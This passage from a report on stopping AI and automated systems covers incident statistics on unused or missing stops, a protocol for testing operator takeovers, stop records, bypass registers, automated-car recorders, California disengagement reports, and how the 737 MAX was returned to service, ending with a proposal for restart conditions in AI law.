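| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
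| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Built-in stops were therefore the rarest kind. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an example of the most common kind. In 2016, the company took Tay offline within a day of its launch, after it began producing racist output.

Perez then asked whether someone could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 incidents a stop was available and nobody used it. In 632 a stop was possible, but the technology or the authority to use it was missing. Perez judged none of the incidents impossible to stop even in principle.

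Of the 632 missing stops, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked technology. The proportions depend heavily on the type of harm.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

A program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending shows the first kind of gap. Courts could have stopped using it at any time, but no institution was responsible for suspending it. A security robot that ran into a small child in a shopping centre shows the second, because it could not detect the danger in time. Among systems that act over several steps with little supervision, such as driverless cars, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in 5. So for machines that can injure people, the first step is usually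 to build a better way of stopping them.

These numbers depend on difficult judgements. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident separately. Perez settled their disagreements by rules fixed in advance and decided the hardest cases personally. The table shows how often the models agreed before their disagreements were settled. *Kappa* adjusts for agreement by chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance.

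| Judgement | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI was central to the harm | 91% | 0.47 |
| What stopped the system, if anything | 80% | 0.46 |
| Whether a stop was feasible | 60% | 0.32 |

The finding that most systems kept running is therefore better supported than the division between unused and missing stops. Perez also checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, mostly harder ones, and changed 5. There is no agreement figure for the split between authority and technology, which also depends on a rule that counted deepfakes and similar content on platforms as lacking authority. Someone who thinks platforms cannot reliably detect such content would move many of those cases to the technology category.

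What counts as a stop is also debatable in some cases. Perez did not count it as a stop when the shopping centre removed its robots within days, but did when Uber suspended its test programme in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

The larger difficulty is that the database collects things that went wrong. If an operator notices a fault and switches a system off before it hurts anyone, probably no one will report it. The database includes near harms, but their number is unknown. The 80% therefore applies only to reported incidents and doesn't estimate how often people fail to stop AI systems. For the same reason, the 340 unused stops don't show how often people hesitate. They do show that an available control often goes unused, and an organisation can only measure how often this happens with its own system by testing.

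### A test protocol

Hardware tests show that a stop works when someone uses it, but testing whether people use it in time requires a different procedure. Suppose a company's remote operators supervise delivery robots, and a fault can make a robot roll off the pavement into the road. The designers calculate that the robot must be back on the pavement within 12 seconds of the fault. All figures in this example are invented.

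1. **Set the pass criteria first.** The company decides that at least 95% of takeovers must succeed within 12 seconds, and that it wants 95% confidence in the result. It can run 59 trials and allow no failures, or 93 trials and allow one. Operators who really succeed 99% of the time would pass the shorter test only 55% of the time and the longer one 76% of the time. The company must choose before it starts, because adding trials after a failure would make the test easier to pass.
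2. **Test the people who will do the job.** They include new staff, night staff and deputies. As far as possible, each trial should use a different person, since 59 trials on six experienced operators mainly show what those six can do. Each person's first trial is the most informative, because practice makes later ones faster.
3. **Do not announce the trials.** Staff know that tests will happen at some point in the next two months, but not when. A robot on a closed street can develop the fault during an ordinary shift, with someone beside it who can stop it independently.
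4. **Keep the workload realistic.** The operator has the usual number of robots, telephone calls and false alarms. Some trials should take place near the end of a shift. Others should present a harmless oddity that needs no intervention, so that an operator cannot pass by stopping everything.
5. **Time the whole event.** The clock starts when the fault begins and runs until the robot and its surroundings are in a safe state. The time that the machine takes to stop is included.
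6. **Count everyone.** An operator who never responds, or who stops the wrong robot, has failed the trial. The company reports the number of failures and the slowest times along with the median.

One trial might produce this record:

| Event | Seconds after the fault |
|---|---|
| The alarm sounds | 1.5 |
| The operator looks at the right screen | 4.0 |
| The operator presses stop | 6.5 |
| The robot stands still, half in the road | 8.0 |
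| The operator has driven it back onto the pavement | 14.0 |

The trial failed because the system reached the safe state 2 seconds too late, even though the operator pressed the button 5 seconds after the alarm. Timing only the button press would have made the response look comfortably fast. Two steps offer ways to save time. The operator spent 2.5 seconds finding the right screen, which the software could open automatically, and 6 seconds moving a robot that could perhaps back up by itself. Telling the operator to react faster would be the least reliable fix.

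The company has to run the full set of trials again if it changes the screen or the robot, and it should also repeat them if it gives each operator more robots to supervise. A 95% success rate may be enough if the robot also stops by itself at the kerb. If the operator is the only protection, 1 failure in 20 is far too many, and showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 would take 299 trials without a failure. Building the automatic stop is probably cheaper than running that many trials.

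## Recording a stop and deciding whether to restart

Unlike a test, a real stop usually has no observer timing it, so investigators depend on what people and machines recorded at the time. The decision to restart depends on the same records, because nobody can show that a repair removed a fault without knowing what the fault was.

### What to write before the first stop

Operators need two documents before the system starts work. The *operating instructions* explain when and how to use each control, and what may keep moving afterwards. The *technical file* contains the evidence for those instructions, such as the measured stopping time and the test that produced it.

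The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to assess the human oversight measures needed in their technical documentation (Annex IV) and to describe those measures to deployers in the instructions (Article 13(3)(d)). Perez points out that the only technical measures these provisions name are those that help people interpret the system's output. A provider could therefore describe a dashboard in detail and say little about the stop button. Omitting the technical documentation altogether is riskier, because a national authority must restrict, prohibit or recall a system if its documentation stays missing.

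Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 requires developers to describe their plan for a *rollback* (a return to an earlier version) and how they would turn features off. They must also state how long each change takes to reach every *endpoint* (every device or server that runs the system).

Suppose a hospital has 500 tablets running a faulty dosing program. A rollback reaches 490 of them in ten minutes. The other ten are switched off in cupboards and will run the faulty version when someone turns them on, perhaps three weeks later. An accurate record would then list the time to complete the rollback as three weeks, although most tablets take ten minutes. Recording that figure may also prompt a better design, in which a tablet checks its version before it calculates a dose.

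Under MANAGE 2.4, NIST suggests five questions for an organisation to document:

- What are the roles, responsibilities and delegated authorities of the people involved?
- Did the organisation set up a risk management system for the AI?
- What testing has it done to find the system's errors and limitations?
- How far has it established procedures for retiring the system?
- How did it use assessments to decide whether to expand, continue or decommission the system?

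None of these covers how long the control takes to work or when someone last tried it, so an organisation should add both.

Companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, can file most of these records under its headings. However, in its comparison, NIST matches decommissioning only to the standard's general control on operation and monitoring, so these companies should give decommissioning reports their own heading.

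### One form for three controls

Every record of a stop needs to include the system and its software version, what triggered the action, who acted and with what authority, and when the first sign appeared, when the person decided to act and when the system reached a safe state. The remaining fields depend on which control the person used.

| Field | Supersession | Disengagement | Deactivation |
|---|---|---|---|
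| Who does the task now | The person or backup that took over | Nobody, or a named substitute | The permanent replacement, if there is one |
| What may still take effect | Instructions the system issued before the handover | Pending actions, and who cancelled them | Remaining copies, accounts and connections |
| What allows the system to run again | The condition for handing the task back | The repair, the test and the person who releases it | A new approval, and the body that must give it |
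| Next deadline | The end of the substitute's shift | The date for repairing or withdrawing the system | The date for checking that nothing has restarted |

Suppose one of a hospital's delivery robots clips a door frame. A porter takes over the delivery, and an hour later the supervisor takes the robot out of service. These actions need separate entries. If the supervisor edits the porter's entry instead of adding a new one, anyone reading the record will think the robot stopped at once, and nobody will investigate the hour it stayed in service.

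The machine should send its *event log* to a separate computer as events happen, because cutting the power can corrupt a log stored on the machine. Among the AI instruments Perez examined, only a Chinese rule partly covers what to preserve after a stop. It requires providers of human-like AI services to store the relevant records when they limit or stop a service because of a major security threat.

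In the *incident review*, investigators look for the cause, but legal reporting deadlines may pass before they find it. Under the AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to disclose a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The form should therefore record what people observed separately from what they suspect. Otherwise, an early guess such as "sensor fault" can be repeated until it becomes the official cause.

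The last document in a deactivation is a *decommissioning report*, which records that someone completed and checked the steps for taking the system out of service. It should also record where any archived copy is and who may open it.

### Bypass registers

In this section, a bypass means switching off a protective function, as when a technician disables a pressure shutdown to calibrate its sensor. A *bypass register* lists every protection that is currently off. Each entry records the reason for the bypass, who approved it, what temporarily replaces the protection (such as an operator watching a gauge), and when the bypass expires. It later also records who restored and tested the protection.

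The expiry time matters because a forgotten bypass can add more to the probability of failure than all random faults combined. The warehouse cart with one stop channel, tested yearly, had an average probability of failing on demand of 0.0044. If a technician leaves the channel bypassed for one week in the year, that probability increases by 168 / 8,760, or 0.019, to about 0.024. The stop then fails about once in 42 demands instead of once in 230, and drops from the SIL 2 band to SIL 1.

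A bypass should end automatically at its expiry time only if restoring the protection is safe. A speed limit on a cart can return by itself. But if the sensor is still disconnected, switching the shutdown back on could trip the whole plant. In that case the register should raise an alarm, and a supervisor should either have the protection restored or approve a new bypass with a new expiry time. Supervisors should also count renewals, since a bypass extended ten times is a permanent change to the design that nobody has assessed.

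### The recorder in an automated car

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a recorder called the *Data Storage System for Automated Driving*. It shows whether the driver or the software was in control at a given time, and why control changed. The United Nations text requires entries for these events, among others:

| Event | Causes the recorder must distinguish |
|---|---|
| The system switches on | None |
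| The system switches off | The off switch; steering; or braking or accelerating while holding the wheel |
| The system demands that the driver take over | A planned event; an unplanned event; an unavailable driver; an absent or unbelted driver; a system failure; braking; accelerating; use of the indicator |
| The software reduces or suppresses the driver's input | None |
| An emergency manoeuvre starts or ends | None |
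| A minimal risk manoeuvre starts | None |
| A severe failure occurs | The lane-keeping system or the vehicle |
| The car detects a collision | None |

Pressing the brake pedal can therefore produce an entry for a switch-off if the driver is holding the wheel, or for a demand to take over if not.

Each entry has a date, a time to the nearest second and the software version. Suppose a recorder shows a demand for the driver to take over at 08:14:02, the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre at 08:14:12 and a steering override at 08:14:15. The driver took control 13 seconds after the demand, when the car had already begun to stop. A log with only "system off, 08:14:15" would not show that the driver responded late.

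The recorder is too coarse to measure fast takeovers accurately. A demand at 0.9 seconds past the minute and an override at 3.1 seconds could appear as 0 and 3, so a takeover that took 2.2 seconds would be recorded as 3.

The recorder must survive a crash of the severity used in standard impact tests, remain readable without the car's main power, and resist tampering. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. A note in the regulation equates 2,500 entries with six months of use, or about 14 a day. An investigator who starts looking for a pattern after eight months may find the first cases overwritten, unless the manufacturer has been copying the data.

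In a meeting report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the UN experts say the recorder's main purpose is to monitor safety and show when the automation was in control. Others may use the data to settle liability, but the experts did not design the requirements for that. National law determines who can see the data. It may also require removing dates and times from data that investigators retrieve together with the car's crash recorder, leaving only the interval before the crash.

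According to UN News (2026), the pending UN regulation on fully automated driving would also require a recorder and could take effect at the end of January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* recommends logging each time the car leaves the conditions its software can handle, and storing continuous sensor and movement data around a collision. This would help investigators establish what the software detected, which a list of control changes cannot show. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, describe work on the detailed data list for the British government.

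Drivers may benefit too. Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a car that a person can also drive must show on its own display when the automation switched on and off. A driver who disputes a speeding fine could then check, without hiring a specialist, whether the automation was driving at the time.

### California's disengagement reports

For about a decade, California required companies testing automated cars on public roads to report their *disengagements* each year. The regulation defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology detected a failure or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. For cars without a driver, the second condition was that the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required deactivation. In this report's terms, most of these events were supersessions, since the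 driver carried on with the trip.

The definition depended on a judgement about what safety required, and companies could judge differently. Suppose two companies each record 40 driver takeovers in 300,000 miles. The first reports all 40, or one per 7,500 miles. The second replays each event in a simulator, concludes that only two takeovers were necessary, and reports one per 150,000 miles, which makes its cars look 20 times better even though they drove the same.

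The figures are also hard to compare because a mile on an empty suburban road is easier than a mile in central San Francisco. Cautious drivers take over earlier, so a company that trains its drivers well may report more disengagements. Publicly ranking companies by their totals gives them a reason to discourage takeovers, which is dangerous during testing.

The reports also left out much of the driving. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, but they did not have to report disengagements that occurred while driving under permits that allow commercial service.

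New rules in April 2026 abolished the disengagement reports. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, California DMV complains that companies overreported routine deactivations unrelated to safety. In its final reasons, the agency describes the old reporting duty as covering any deactivation, even a precautionary one. That is broader than the definition, which suggests that the regulator and the companies had not agreed on one reading.

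During testing with a driver, companies must now report a takeover only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the software from driving reliably. This should remove many trivial entries, but it may also remove important ones. If every component works and the software still misreads a construction zone, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. Police notices may catch some of these cases. Since July 2026, officers who observe a suspected traffic violation have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech. But officers won't see a violation if the test driver takes over before the car breaks a rule.

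The change also ends the old series of figures. A company's count for 2027 will probably be lower than its count for 2025 even if its cars have not improved.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company reports no disengagements in 300,000 miles. If disengagements occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is

P = e^(−r × m).

The highest rate that is still compatible with the clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, r × m must be about 3, and

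r = 3 / 300,000 = 1 per 100,000 miles.

The true rate may be anywhere from zero to one per 100,000 miles. To show that it is below one per million miles, the company would need 3 million miles without a disengagement.

The result applies only to the system that drove those miles. If the company replaced its software after 250,000 miles, the current version has a clean record of 50,000 miles, which is compatible with a rate as high as about one per 17,000 miles.

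If one company reports no disengagements in 300,000 miles and a second reports three over the same distance, the difference is poor grounds for preferring the first. If both have the same true rate, each of the three events was equally likely to happen to either company, so the chance that all three happen to the same one is 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four.

### Resetting is not restarting

After an emergency stop, three separate actions should come before the machine moves again: releasing the button, resetting the control system after confirming that the machine is clear, and giving a new start command. The drilling machine that Control Design describes restarted without a new start command because its program kept the motor's run command in a *latched* output, which holds its value until the program clears it.

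To fix this, the program should clear every run command when it detects a stop, and start up in a mode that waits for the operator. Testers can check this by stopping the machine during each operation, releasing the stop button and confirming that nothing moves. They should repeat the test with a power cut, since power can return when nobody is watching.

Restoring a software agent's access can trigger latched commands, just as releasing a stop button can on a machine. If a company blocks an agent's access to the bank on Monday and restores it on Thursday, the agent may immediately send three days of queued payments, including some that a clerk has already made by hand. The company should empty or review the queue before it lets the agent run.

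### Showing that the fault has gone

NIST advises organisations to document and review every incident that leads to a bypass or deactivation, which here means removing the AI from the task. The review should cover the root cause, the impacts, and whether the organisation can mitigate the problem and redeploy the system. Organisations should also preserve material for forensic, regulatory and legal review, set criteria for redeploying updated components, and decommission any component that cannot meet them.

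NIST says the criteria should take account of "trustworthy characteristics", such as safety, reliability and security, but sets no thresholds and does not say who should decide. To see what the criteria might contain, suppose the hospital's robots used to clip a door frame about once in 500 trips, and a technician has changed their steering software.

A trial of 500 clean trips would be weak evidence. By the formula above, robots with the old fault would complete 500 trips without a collision 37% of the time, but 1,500 only 5% of the time. Completing 1,500 trips would take the full fleet five days at 300 trips a day, but a single robot would need 60 days at 25 trips a day.

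A direct test is quicker. If the old software hit that door frame on one pass in 20, 59 clean passes in a row would be about as convincing, and one robot could make them in an afternoon. But the direct test checks only the door frame. If the new software steers wider and scrapes the opposite wall, ordinary trips are more likely to reveal it. The hospital should do the direct test first, then return a few robots under supervision, and release the rest after the 1,500 trips.

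The criteria should also state what would halt the trial. Otherwise, a supervisor under pressure to restore deliveries may decide that a single scrape on the fourth day does not count. For the same reason, someone other than the technician who made the repair or the manager who needs the robots should approve the restart.

When the review finds no cause, the fault may return at any time, and a clean trial shows only that it is rare. The hospital could still let the robots run where a collision would do little harm, such as a basement corridor at night, with extra logging to record the next failure.

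### How the 737 MAX returned

Regulators needed much less evidence to ground the Boeing 737 MAX than to return it to service. The FAA prohibited flights on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash and after several other regulators had already acted. It had new information from the wreckage about the aircraft's configuration just after take-off, and more precise satellite data on its path. The configuration and path were both similar enough to those in the Lion Air accident to suggest a shared cause.

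The decision to lift the order took 20 months and drew on several groups, whose work the FAA's 2020 review of the aircraft describes.

| Who | What they contributed |
|---|---|
| Boeing | The redesign, its safety analysis and test results |
| FAA engineers and test pilots | A review of Boeing's analysis, and certification flights in mid-2020 |
| A technical advisory board from the FAA, NASA, the US Air Force and a federal transport research centre | A check by experts who had not worked on the original certification |
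| Regulators from the US, Canada, Brazil and the European Union | Trials of the proposed training with airline pilots of varied experience |
| Airlines, pilots, victims' families and others | Comments on the draft conditions, published in August 2020 |
| The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson | A flight at the controls in September, and the decision |

Dickson signed the order on 18 November 2020, but before returning each aircraft to service, airlines had to install the new flight control software, which limits MCAS, and new display software that warns pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. They also had to separate certain wires, adopt revised flight procedures, including those for the cutout switches, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers. Pilots needed new training, including simulator time. For aircraft built during the grounding, the FAA issued each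 airworthiness certificate itself instead of delegating the task to Boeing. The first American passenger flight followed on 29 December.

This procedure requires separate checks of three things that a single approval could have confused: whether the design is sound, whether the crews are ready, and whether a particular aircraft has the changes. A software company could do the same by approving the repaired version, retraining the people who supervise it, and confirming that each server runs it. The failed installation at Knight Capital shows why the last check matters.

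The evidence was weaker because much of it came from Boeing, whose earlier analysis had failed, and because the FAA kept many of the technical documents confidential. A passengers' group sued to see them and lost. The advisory board and the foreign regulators partly made up for this, because they could examine material that the public could not. The foreign regulators also made their own decisions. When the European Union and Canada allowed flights in January 2021, they let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, a step the FAA had not included.

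### Restart conditions in AI rules

AI law has no equivalent procedure. Perez found that none of the forty AI instruments sets out who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. The EU AI Act requires a halt "in a safe state" but does not specify what must happen next. After Anthropic added a safeguard, Fable 5 returned in stages, on terms the company and the government worked out during the stoppage.

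An AI system in an aircraft or a medical device may be subject to its sector's restart rules, but there may be no such rules for a general-purpose model or a software agent. Without them, a company can restart a dangerous system too early, or an official can keep a harmless one switched off indefinitely, and neither has to meet a stated test.

Perez proposes that an emergency order to stop AI activity should state its reasons, the conditions for resuming, and who may certify that those conditions are met. The order should lapse after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary. Affected parties should also get a prompt review.

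The authority often cannot list every technical condition for a restart when it orders the stop. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it already expected to require changes to MCAS, but the requirements for wire separation and simulator training came out of the later review. The authority can still state in the first order who will decide, who will independently check the operator's evidence and when the next review will take place, then add technical conditions as the investigation continues. For the hospital's robots, the first order might need only four lines: all 12 robots stay out of service; the safety officer decides on their return; an engineer from outside the logistics team checks the repair; and the order lapses on Friday at noon unless the safety officer renews it with reasons.
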